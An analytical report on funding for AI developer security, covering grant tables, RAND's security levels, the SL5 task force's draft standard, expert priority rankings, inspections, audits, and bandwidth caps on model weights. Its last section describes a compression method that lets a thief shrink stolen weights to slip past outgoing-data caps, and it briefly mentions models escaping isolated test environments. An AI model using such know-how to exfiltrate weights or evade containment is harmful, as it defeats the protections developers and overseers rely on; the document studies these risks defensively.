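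The Foresight Institute gives away $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, but not all of this protects AI developers. Its examples of past work include tests of language models' hacking abilities and security training for businesses that use such models. The recipients named in its *Secure AI Grant* include a specialist security company, Mileva Security Labs, but also the forecasting site Metaculus. The institute does not give the amounts beside their names. By autumn 2025 it was changing the programme's focus and expected to fund only a few exceptional projects in that quarter's round.

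Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, and estimates $350 million for 2026 by doubling the growth in the first half of the year. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in 2023. It pools money from several donors and tries to fill urgent gaps quickly. AISTOF has raised $30 million in three years but has not reported its spending. These totals are for AI safety as a whole, with no separate figure for security.

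Small grants matter in this field because a security engineer may want to try an idea for a few months before leaving a well-paid job. Coefficient Giving preferred that other funders take projects costing less than $200,000 a year. One of those funders, the Long-Term Future Fund, closed in 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. The new Transformative AI Fund started with about $1 million.

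### Money from companies and governments

Developers and charitable donors have jointly supported one fund, which the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes as a programme worth over $10 million that began in October 2023. The funders were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Jaan Tallinn and three foundations. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, took over running the fund when the Meridian Institute, which had managed it, announced that it was closing.

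In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that had received more than $5 million in total. Three clearly concern cybersecurity, and all three measure how AI helps attackers or how well it performs cyber operations. Morgan State University, for example, is comparing people who do cyber operations with and without AI tools. None of the 11 titles mentions protecting AI companies from theft or sabotage. Developers could in principle share the cost of protections that help them all, but they used this joint fund for other work. They may cooperate on their own security in other ways.

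OpenAI's own grant programme for AI in cyber defence is smaller still. OpenAI set aside $1 million and planned to award it in increments of $10,000, partly as credit for using its models.

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, based partly on $130 million in grants already announced. Cybersecurity is one of the foundation's priorities. A grant that protected OpenAI's model weights would also protect the foundation's wealth, and it might pay for something OpenAI would otherwise have bought. A grant to a critic of OpenAI's security could reduce that wealth.

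Public grants come with different obligations, since an agency spends taxpayers' money and has to follow government policy. AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes the programme of a British government body that funds outside research on AI security and safety. The institute also supports research that is not information security, such as work by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris on how rules and incentives could keep advanced AI under control. The totals that follow therefore exclude company and public money.

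### Security grants on the public record

The clearest example of a grant in this field is the $264,666 that Open Philanthropy gave over two years for a project on securing advanced AI systems against cyber theft, led by Brianna Rosen and Ciaran Martin (*University of Oxford AI Cybersecurity Project*). Open Philanthropy does not give the grant's date, but the aggregator Longterm Wiki lists the same amount and dates it to November 2024 (*Grant fMMStl4R8m*).

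Other small grants paid for training. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Israel Information Security Talent Development* records a grant for a pilot programme, and Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Cybersecurity Bootcamp* records one for a bootcamp for students interested in AI safety. Good Ventures also paid the AI company Conjecture to teach twenty people about securing advanced AI systems.

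The first table lists these grants and others that went to security training or to organisations working mainly on protecting AI systems. Amounts for the Survival and Flourishing Fund combine what different donors gave.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | University of Oxford | $264,666 | November 2024 | Securing advanced AI against cyber theft |
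| Open Philanthropy | Effective Altruism Israel | $139,228 | Not given | Pilot for developing information security talent |
| Good Ventures | Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | $42,807 | December 2024 | Cybersecurity bootcamp |
| Good Ventures | Conjecture | $223,134 | June 2025 | Four-week AI security bootcamp |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | TamperSec | $461,000 | 2024 | General support |
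| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Ulyssean | $186,000 | 2025 | General support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | TamperSec | $598,000 | 2026 | Hardware security for verification and protecting weights |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Security Level 5 | $439,000 | 2026 | General support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Ulyssean | $338,000 | 2026 | AI verification and security tools |

These nine grants total $2.7 million. Several much larger grants overlap with developer security but also serve other purposes. The largest, listed in Good Ventures' *Grants Database* for June 2025, went to OpenMined Foundation for secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of hardware used in confidential computing. The enclaves are for evaluating language models, so the immediate aim is to let outsiders test a model rather than to prevent its theft. Open Philanthropy also funded a project on zero-knowledge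 proofs, cryptography that lets a developer prove something about a model without revealing its weights.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | OpenMined Foundation | $10,943,400 | June 2025 | Secure enclaves for evaluating models |
| Good Ventures | Center for a New American Security | $8,324,325 | June 2025 | AI Security and Stability Program |
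| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Eight other grants in the chip round | $3,638,000 | 2024 | General support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Trustless TEE | $1,174,000 | 2026 | General support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 | 2025 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | University of Illinois | $615,000 | Not given | Zero-knowledge proofs for outside evaluations |
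| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Institute for Security and Technology | $400,000 | 2024 | General support |

The second group totals $26.1 million. How much of that protects developers depends on how the recipients used it. For example, the Center for a New American Security is a think tank whose programme could cover military uses of AI as well as the theft of models.

Both tables leave out grants for measuring how well AI can hack. Open Philanthropy funded at least three benchmarks for this. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark* records a grant of $2,937,000. The University of California, Berkeley, received $3,390,000 according to Good Ventures, and New York University received $2,077,350 according to Open Philanthropy. The three grants total $8.4 million, about three times the total of the first table. A developer can use such a benchmark to decide when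 its models are dangerous enough to need stronger protection, but the benchmark does not provide that protection. The tables also omit a $206,464 grant, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Wavefront Security Cybersecurity Services*, that subsidised security for charities.

### What share of AI safety giving this is

The estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million of AI safety grants in 2025. The 2025 grants in the first table total about $409,000, less than 0.1 per cent of that. If every 2025 grant in the second table also counts, the total is $20.7 million, nearly 4 per cent.

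The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round gives a better estimate of security's share of funding because its list covers every kind of project. Security Level 5, TamperSec and Ulyssean received $1.4 million of the expected $63.64 million, or about 2 per cent. Including Trustless TEE raises the share to 4 per cent. Security's share of the AI safety money alone would be slightly higher, since the round also supported work on pandemics and ageing.

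There is no evidence that every funder gives 2 to 4 per cent to developer security. If they did, it would receive roughly $40 million to $70 million of the $1.8 billion that the bulletin's figures imply for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of that $1.8 billion, and its best-known recent commitments were for other work. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is more than five times the combined total of both tables.

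The totals above are probably too low. All three of Good Ventures' 2025 grants in the tables date from June, so its grants from the rest of the year may add a good deal. Coefficient Giving has said that it supported RAND's work on threats to model weights, but the second table lists only the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to RAND. Some grants are never published, and the bulletin's compiler could not find out their total. A donor who follows Longview's advice may give directly, without the gift appearing in a public database. Philanthropists can also buy shares in a security company instead of making a grant.

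Other errors inflate the figures. A grant spread over two or three years appears in full in the year of the award. Money can also be counted twice when one funder supports another, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with the Foresight Institute. On balance, a share of a few per cent is a reasonable guess, with most of the money going to organisations that also do other things.

Even at the upper end of that range, philanthropy could not pay for the security itself. Ladish roughly guessed that the highest level of protection would take about a third of a developer's whole budget. Donors can pay for research, designs and training, and hope that developers or governments will pay for the rest.

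### The case for more donors

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving asked other philanthropists to join the field in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. Its staff wrote that they could typically recommend to outside donors grants that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants, the last ones Good Ventures still considered worth making.

The argument for other donors rests partly on grants that Good Ventures chooses not to make. Some conservative groups, for example, might do useful work on AI policy but are a poor fit for Good Ventures. Policy organisations also need donors whom their audience trusts. A group that works on European policy is better off with European money, and a think tank that wants a government to guard AI laboratories will be more persuasive if its funding does not all come from one couple.

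Many grantees also want no more than half their money to come from a single source, so a dollar from a new donor may allow Good Ventures to give them another dollar. The remaining arguments were that other donors would notice things Coefficient Giving had missed, and that the whole field had too little money. Donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, which Coefficient Giving estimated at about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024.

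The case for having several donors is convincing. The figure of two to five times is harder to rely on, because Coefficient Giving published no calculation behind it and was writing for people whose money it hoped to direct. The figure also described AI safety in general, while a donor who wants to protect model weights would need to know whether good security projects in particular lacked funding. The comparison with climate change does not show this, and it has quickly become dated. If AI safety receives $1.8 billion in 2026, climate giving at its 2023 level would be only five to eight times as large.

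### Depending on one fortune

By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 70 per cent of AI safety grants in 2025 and will provide about 55 per cent in 2026. The fall depends heavily on the estimates for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, which may be wrong.

Coefficient Giving is such a large funder that its mistakes affect the whole field. It has admitted that it was slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and it was glad that AISTOF had already been paying for some of this work. A similar mistake about security could do more damage, because there are fewer specialist funders to correct it. Organisations that depend on Coefficient Giving also have a reason not to criticise its priorities. When it decided that its staff had no time for the governance call, applicants across six subjects lost that opportunity on the same day.

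A large funder can afford to employ specialists and support a hardware project that needs tens of millions of dollars, and it can avoid paying twice for the same research. None of the smaller funds could easily have made the grant to OpenMined.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's own assessors choose its grants, but its money is less independent. Moskovitz provided $1.8 million of the $2.5 million that it recommended in 2026 for Security Level 5, TamperSec, Ulyssean and Trustless TEE. If he lost interest in the subject, or lost much of his fortune, both of the main philanthropic sources of money for developer security would shrink at the same time.

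## Grants for threat research, standards and policy

In 2024 RAND researchers recommended a hardware cap on the data that can leave the machines holding a model's weights, and in 2026 a nonprofit task force wrote the cap into a draft standard. The cap will protect the weights only if a developer adopts the standard, buys the equipment, sets the limit low enough and keeps it there when its own researchers complain about delays. Someone outside the company must also confirm that the limit is real. Donors can pay for the research and drafting, which cost little, but they depend on others for the remaining steps.

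### What became of RAND's study

Coefficient Giving is the donor on record for RAND's work on protecting model weights. In October 2025 it listed "comprehensive threat modeling for model weight security" among the research it had supported. It did not name the study or the amount, but the description fits RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The same list includes Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking ability, which Coefficient Giving described as a key part of pre-release checks on frontier models. It did not claim a comparable result for the work on weights.

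The money probably funded research that the market would not have supplied. A developer has little reason to publish 38 ways to steal from it, and a security company with such a list would rather sell it. RAND could also ask the same questions of government specialists and staff at competing developers, who would probably have told a rival developer less.

RAND's five levels have since become the usual way to talk about security at AI developers. Thiergart told an audience in May 2025 that most of them had probably read the report. Anthropic once promised to reach SL4 and now recommends roughly that level to the whole industry. According to *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) by Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Nevo objected that SL2 would not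 stop a crime syndicate or an insider, an objection made possible by the shared scale, which lets anyone look up what SL2 leaves out. Nevo could be less specific about OpenAI's framework, which at the time named no concrete security measures or benchmarks for models that made biological or chemical terrorism more likely.

A company can cite RAND without committing itself to much. Stelling and colleagues quote a framework whose security measures follow RAND's recommendations. The company promised to apply them once its models proved proficient at certain dangerous tasks, and to make theft extremely difficult for criminals and "eventually state-level actors". It didn't say when the protection would extend to state-level actors or how difficulty would be measured. Stelling and colleagues scored it zero for matching its danger thresholds with measurable containment standards.

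Evidence that the study changed what developers do is much weaker. Anthropic's planned controls resemble RAND's SL3 benchmark, but RAND had interviewed senior staff at frontier companies, so the ideas may have come from the companies. There is also evidence against such an effect. Thiergart mentioned in 2025 that researchers had model weights on their laptops, which suggests that at least one developer had not adopted even a basic measure, and Anthropic has since weakened its own commitments. RAND's donors can fairly claim that outsiders now notice when a developer weakens its commitments and can say by how much.

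### A task force for SL5

RAND described SL5 in 2024 but did not work out how a company could reach it and still do research. The SL5 Task Force began working on that problem in March 2025. Thiergart led it with Philip Reiner, the chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. The institute says in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it incubated the project.

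Thiergart counted about 40 members of the Security Level 5 Taskforce in May 2025, and by March 2026 about 100 people were taking part in its technical work alone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes two tracks. In the executive track, decision-makers from developers, chip suppliers, data-centre operators and government identify obstacles and try to get them removed. In the technical track, engineers and researchers work in five groups covering machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel.

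The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within months of deciding to. It doesn't ask them to adopt SL5 now. Its web page gives a switching time of three to six months and its draft standard gives six, while the Institute for Security and Technology's staff profile of Lisa Thiergart gives one to three. Nobody has made the switch yet, so all these figures are targets.

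It is easier to persuade companies to keep SL5 open as an option than to accept it as an obligation, because they can prepare for it without slowing their research today or agreeing with anyone about when the danger will become serious. But a developer must pay much of the cost before deciding to switch, since it can't switch in six months unless it already has the shielded buildings, special hardware and vetted staff. It also has to recognise in time that it needs to switch, which is difficult when the most likely attackers try to stay hidden.

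The project has since become an organisation called Security Level 5. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, lists Thiergart as chief executive of Security Level 5 and says it is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. MATS's notice for applicants, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, describes plans to test a prototype's physical security and measure how well isolated networks perform. The organisers expected the work to produce new companies and research programmes, and thought developers would need the technology within one to two years.

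Donors have disclosed only part of the task force's budget. The $439,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round would pay the six people on the task force's published team about $73,000 each for a year. Frontier developers pay security engineers far more, so the task force presumably has other income. The Foresight Institute's page *Lisa Thiergart* lists the task force under the institute's AI security programme for 2026, apparently as a grantee, but gives no amount.

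### Filling in the blanks of a government catalogue

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the task force's requirements, published in March. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each control is a general instruction, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in. An overlay keeps the instruction, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what SL5 would add. The draft covers only measures that take years to arrange. Later versions will build on the rules for American defence systems that hold secret information.

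The draft puts a developer's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, isolated groups of machines called "weight enclaves" hold the protected models and run only code that staff have tested and signed. The public has no access, because Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that uses its best models to automate its own research. The draft therefore does not address the hard problem of serving customers at SL5.

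The cap on outgoing data falls under NIST control SC-7(10), which requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test its defences at intervals it chooses. Thiergart and colleagues add a requirement that hardware limit how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so that theft would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. They have not settled on the limit, but a hypothetical example shows the trade-off. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to leave the enclave. At a tenth of that speed it would take about 230 days, and the enclave could still send out roughly 25,000 tokens of text per second, enough for 500 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. A company with many thousands of agents would need more.

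Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to stay under the cap. The developer could remove a model's internal reasoning before sending its answer, or move the systems that need the most data inside the enclave. Training one model across several sites is harder because the sites constantly exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft, staff would have to carry any data above the limit between enclaves on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible. The cap also does little to protect algorithmic insights, which are small enough to pass through it quickly.

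Control AC-3(2) requires two people to approve certain actions, and NIST lets each organisation decide which ones. The draft focuses on operations involving protected models and their encryption keys. One of the two people must hold the highest of the task force's five sensitivity levels, which are a private substitute for government security clearances. The company can divide a key so that neither person can use it alone. A spy would then have to recruit or deceive a second employee. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

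Control PE-2(3) gives organisations several ways to decide who may enter the building without an escort. The draft again requires the highest sensitivity level, and adds that two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else needs a continuous escort, including repair technicians and employees one level down. To assign the levels, a company would ask staff for disclosures modelled on the US government's security clearance form. It would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a state's agents, and list this as an open question.

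### From a draft to a changed building

The task force has consulted people who would have to carry out its standard. The draft thanks OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, but states that naming them does not necessarily signal their endorsement. Even a security chief who gives useful advice on a standard may fail to persuade the chief executive to pay for it.

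Anthropic's 2026 experiments with isolated workflows partly overlap with the draft. The draft may have influenced them, or both may reflect what RAND published in 2024. For a funder, the best evidence of adoption would be an early purchase that a developer would make only to reach SL5, such as a shielded building or a contract for chips with particular protections. The draft stresses that chip makers must design these protections before production, so a developer that waits until it needs them will be too late to get them.

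Thiergart has suggested that governments could make early investment in security worthwhile by offering cheaper electricity to companies that reach a certain security level, or by exempting them from some building regulations. Both incentives would appeal to developers that are short of power and want to build quickly. They would also give companies a reason to claim they had reached the level even if they had not.

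The draft leaves so much to a company's judgement that the company could comply only on paper. The developer decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered", so it could set the threshold just above its current best model. It also chooses which actions need two approvals. The draft bases its buildings on the American system of secure government rooms, but it lets the company's own security chief or site manager accredit each site, a job that officials do in the American system. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. An employee would find it hard to fail a building that their superiors have spent heavily on and want to start using.

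### Eighteen priorities from 26 people at most

In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues published *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda for the whole field that addresses funders among others. They began by inviting 30 experts to interviews, and five accepted. From these conversations they drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then met for a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They proposed more projects, the researchers removed duplicates, and the participants rated the importance of the projects from 1 to 5. Seven other experts later rated how much effort each project would take. Researchers also searched public sources for serious existing efforts, and combined the three kinds of evidence into one score:

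cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 stands for the new project. If two groups already work on a problem, the formula assigns a third group one-third of the value. This adjusts sensibly for crowding, but it treats every group as equally able and leaves out work that companies and governments keep secret.

This table ranks the projects by their scores. Gekker and colleagues merged some projects and removed one from the second list, so their summary tables differ slightly.

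| Rank | Most important | Score | Most cost-effective | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | Hub for security guidance and training material | 2.29 |
| 2 | Government threat intelligence for developers | 46.75 | Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 1.74 |
| 3 | Permission rules for AI agents | 46.00 | Specifications for elite test attacks | 1.27 |
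| 4 | Confidential computing | 42.73 | Plans for responding to incidents | 1.00 |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | Risk management for AI agents | 0.84 |
| 6 | Public-private investment in security | 38.50 | Threat models of AI attacking its own host | 0.65 |
| 7 | Channels for sharing information | 37.89 | Protocols for reporting incidents | 0.59 |
| 8 | Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | Technical security standards | 0.54 |
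| 9 | Tamper-proof module for weights | 35.54 | Analysis linking hacking abilities to social harm | 0.53 |
| 10 | Provable limits on what an AI can do | 35.20 | Shared terminology | 0.51 |

The lists have little in common. The most important projects mostly need a government or years of engineering, while the most cost-effective are mostly documents. The hub for guidance ranks first for cost-effectiveness although it scored only 8.75 for importance. Cost-effectiveness here is importance divided by a figure that combines effort and crowding, which is about 4 for the hub and about 2,000 for confidential computing. This figure varies several hundredfold among the projects in the table and importance only about fivefold, so the cost-effectiveness list mainly shows which projects are easy and neglected.

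That is useful to someone with a small budget and a few months. A donor with $50 million can't spend much of it on a hub or a glossary, however well they score, and neither would do much to keep out state attackers. The formula also counts a project's full importance once it is finished, even though documents are easy to finish and developers can ignore them easily.

The order of the first list is also sensitive to small changes in ratings. Before averaging, the researchers converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide. If ten people all give a project a 4, its average is 10, and if three of them change to a 5, the average rises to 37. With at most 14 participants, one person moving from 4 to 5 adds more than six points, which exceeds the gap between first and fifth place. A deterrence strategy and threat intelligence are effectively tied,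 but participants disagreed more about the deterrence strategy than about most projects and less about threat intelligence, which therefore has broader support.

Only auditing protocols rank in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. Readers of the summary could easily miss this, because Gekker and colleagues left auditing out of the published list of cost-effective projects. They explain in an appendix that they had already listed it among the important projects and wanted to make room for another subject.

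### Advice from people who sell the remedy

The same auditing protocols could benefit Irregular, the security auditor whose employees helped write the paper and design the interviews and workshop. The disclosure statement also lists specifications for test attacks, security standards and public-private partnerships among the recommendations that could help the company. Another contributor co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and several recommendations about agents match its products.

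Irregular's influence over the result had limits. Outside experts gave the importance and effort ratings. RAND appointed reviewers with no stake in the outcome, showed them the disclosures and asked whether the method could favour the interested parties. The published top ten also left out auditing, which suggests that the list was not meant to promote an auditing business. But whoever words the original list of projects can make some sound more urgent or practical than others, and a reviewer who reads the finished paper may not be able to detect this.

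The overlap among the people doing this work is perhaps a bigger problem than financial interest. Dan Lahav of Irregular helped to write both RAND's study of model weights and the agenda. Vijay Bolina, a former head of security at Google DeepMind, helped to write the agenda, and the SL5 draft's acknowledgements include him and two of the agenda's contributors from Irregular. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a young field where few people know how frontier developers work, but it makes agreement among the study, the SL5 draft and the agenda much weaker evidence than agreement among independent work. A funder could learn a good deal by paying people outside this group, such as former intelligence officers or bank security chiefs, to challenge the assumptions these documents share.

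### A sprint at public expense

Some protections exceed what donors or developers can provide. In a proposal published by the American think tank Institute for Progress, Nevo calls for a national sprint in which the US government would develop the means of reaching SL5 within two to three years. The White House would coordinate the defence, energy and commerce departments, the intelligence agencies and science funders. Nevo argues partly that developers do not bear all the harm from a breach. For example, a back door that a foreign state plants for use in a future war does not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime.

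The most expensive part is a data centre that could withstand a top-priority state attack. Nevo proposes a study of whether to convert an existing site or build a new one, followed by small pilot sites that only run finished models. Engineers would test equipment at the pilots, and a developer could move a model there in an emergency if it found after training that the model was strategically important. The government would then build and own full-scale sites and run them with private partners, much as it runs its national laboratories. Nevo puts the cost in the tens of billions of dollars, at least ten times what donors may give to all of AI safety in 2026.

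Other parts are cheaper and could begin separately. The military's research agency, DARPA, would extend its work on automatically rewriting old software in safer programming languages. American spy agencies would attack important AI systems every three months, using methods forbidden to private testers, including physical break-ins and the agencies' own stocks of undisclosed software flaws. Developers would have to repair critical weaknesses quickly. A company would learn more from such a test than from any written standard, but it would also reveal its weaknesses to a government that may want to control its models.

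Nevo recommends creating these capabilities without necessarily using them yet. Like the task force's plan, the proposal would create an option, which helps it in Washington, where few officials want to slow American AI. Its weakness is that agencies would have to spend heavily to guard against a danger the public can't see. Grants can pay people to write and argue for such a proposal. If Congress later funds a pilot site, a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars could have had an enormous effect, but nobody will be able to tell how much it contributed.

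A deterrence strategy, ranked first for importance in the agenda, would need even less money and more political will. Experts rated the example of a commitment to impose sanctions on any state that steals model weights. Such a threat works only if the victim discovers the theft and can prove who did it, so it depends on better detection.

### Intelligence and background checks

Governments have information about attackers that developers need. An agency might learn that a foreign service is trying to place an agent in a particular research team. It can warn the company only if someone there has a clearance and the warning protects its source. Nevo wants intelligence agencies to collect information specifically on threats to AI systems, report it regularly and speed up clearances for key staff. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study considered this nearly the most important task in the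 field, but its cost-effectiveness score was only 0.14, partly because it requires so much effort. Donors can fund the design of a system for sharing intelligence, but governments would have to supply the intelligence.

Opinion is more divided on staff vetting. Thiergart pointed in 2025 to a Google engineer who had left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Gekker and colleagues cite the Justice Department's 2026 announcement that a former Google engineer had been found guilty of economic espionage and theft of AI secrets. A background check could miss someone who decided to steal only after joining, so vetting must be combined with continued monitoring.

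American law complicates both the monitoring and the screening of staff. The SL5 draft lists privacy and background-check laws in California, where many developers have their offices, and a biometric data law in Illinois as possible obstacles to monitoring. It also leaves open how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard. Nevo suggests changing employment law where necessary and points to the rules for nuclear plants, whose operators already screen workers. The comparison is helpful, but AI developers have to hire within weeks from a small international pool of researchers whom their competitors also want, which nuclear operators rarely have to do. Policy researchers could usefully draft, at modest cost, a vetting law that developers could accept and that would let employees appeal against the results.

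### A prize for letting competitors look

Jaan Tallinn is trying a different approach to the shortage of access, through a prize of $5 million to $20 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund advertises for starting inspections between frontier developers. An independent party would supervise the inspections, and staff from other developers would help carry them out. The inspections would focus on risks that arise before a model's release, such as leaks from a laboratory and models escaping from isolated test environments.

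Tallinn guarantees at least $5 million. He will add one dollar for every two that other donors give, up to another $5 million, so the prize reaches its maximum if they contribute $10 million.

Few outsiders know as well as a competitor's engineers how such systems fail and which shortcuts a hurried team is likely to take. But these engineers are also the people a developer most wants to hide its methods from. The supervisor would have to let them see enough to find a weakness without showing them anything worth copying. Inspectors would leave with whatever they had learned, and a spy at one developer might use an inspection to reach another. Checks on containment may be the easiest to start with, since inspectors can test whether an isolated machine is really isolated without learning how the company trains its models.

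The prize suits a donor, who pays only if inspections begin. But $20 million is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model, so it is unlikely to persuade a developer to accept a risk it would otherwise refuse. It might cover the cost of the supervisor, and it gives employees who already favour inspections a financial argument to take to their managers. The prize might also reward a single well-publicised visit, although inspections would have to continue for years to be useful.

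### No auditor with access

Without inspections or audits, outsiders have only a developer's word that it has met a standard. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has founded a nonprofit, AVERI, to change this. Kahn (2026) reported its launch in January in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

In the same month, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) described in *Frontier AI Auditing* what such an audit could involve. They include researchers from several organisations, and not all of them endorse every claim. The audit they describe requires deep, secure access to information that the company does not publish, and it covers the whole company, including its information security and the models it uses only internally. According to Altiorem's summary, the paper concludes that no reliable mechanism yet exists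 to confirm independently whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate. The paper's proposed remedies include accreditation for auditors and a public body to oversee them, like the one that oversees the auditors of American companies' accounts.

The Frontier Act, the bill before Congress, would create part of this system. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the bill with the same comparison to accounting and argues that developers should not evaluate themselves. The bill's licensed verifiers would judge whether a company's framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds, which would go further than Anthropic's yearly procedural review.

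The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines another American proposal, which would require a federal centre to evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so an understaffed centre would not hold developers back. The proposal also relies on private assessors, a profession that would have to be created. The institute suggests that government staff might do the work faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

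In either arrangement, donors could fund the writing of the tests that assessors need, such as ways to measure a cap on outgoing data or to check that two approvals come from different people. No developer gains much by paying for this work alone. Donors could also pay private assessors, so that they did not depend on fees from the companies they judge. The assessors would still need a developer's consent or a law granting them access to the machines.

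## Grants for protective technology

Only some of the equipment needed to follow the SL5 draft is on the market. Donors have paid for studies and early versions of some of the rest, hoping that chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers will turn them into working products. The simplest of these technologies is a cap on outgoing data, and calculating its effect takes only basic arithmetic.

### How long a theft takes

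A model with a trillion parameters (weights), each stored in 16 bits, takes up two terabytes. A thief who can send data at 100 megabits per second, about the speed of a home broadband line, needs 44 hours to copy it. At one megabit per second, it takes 185 days.

The delay is useful because it gives the developer more time to notice the theft. If the security team has a 1 per cent chance of noticing it on any given day, the thief has a 98 per cent chance of getting the whole file at the higher speed and a 16 per cent chance at the lower one.

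A cap on outgoing bandwidth has to apply to all copies of the weights combined. If ten sites each had their own limit of one megabit per second, a thief who had broken into all of them could take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in under 19 days. A cap also can't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. Developers have begun to use these caps, and Anthropic said in 2025 that its ASL-3 protections included preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth.

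### Shrinking the file first

A thief can compress stolen model weights to send them out faster. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this would help. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, often to a half or a quarter of their original size, but they rarely go much further because the compressed model still has to give good answers quickly. A thief can accept far more damage to the model and repair it after the theft.

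The method divides each layer's weights into small groups and finds a limited set of typical groups, called a codebook. It replaces each group with the number of the closest codebook entry, and compresses the remaining error in the same way up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the codebook and trains the model a little more to restore its abilities.

Brown and colleagues tried this on two small open-weight models from Alibaba, the Qwen2 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They compared it with AQLM, a leading compression method for models that have to run efficiently. The scores below are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25. Before compression, the smaller model scored 56.5 and the larger one 70.5.

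| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller | New method | AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The best result is the smaller model at 1.15 bits per parameter, which lost only 1.6 points. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, which would shorten the theft from 185 days to under 12. The table's figures give about 14-fold, or 13 days. With a 1 per cent daily chance of discovery, the thief's chance of success would rise from 16 to about 87 per cent. Repairing the compressed model took a billion tokens of further training, about 0.01 per cent of what Alibaba had used. A model given the same training from random weights scored no better than guessing,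 so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

MMLU probably understates the damage. On ordinary web text, the compressed model assigned the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did (geometric mean). The larger model did much worse, losing 9 points at 7-fold compression and 22 at 11-fold. It received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the experiment can't show whether its size or the shorter training caused the greater loss.

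For a frontier developer, the most worrying claim is that bigger models compress better, but the evidence for it is indirect. The weights of Llama-3-70B, a much larger model from Meta, stayed close to their original values even when compressed to 0.1 bits per parameter, which would make the file 160 times smaller. But Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to test whether the compressed model still worked. A thief would also want the abilities that set a frontier model apart, and a general knowledge quiz provides little evidence of whether those survive.

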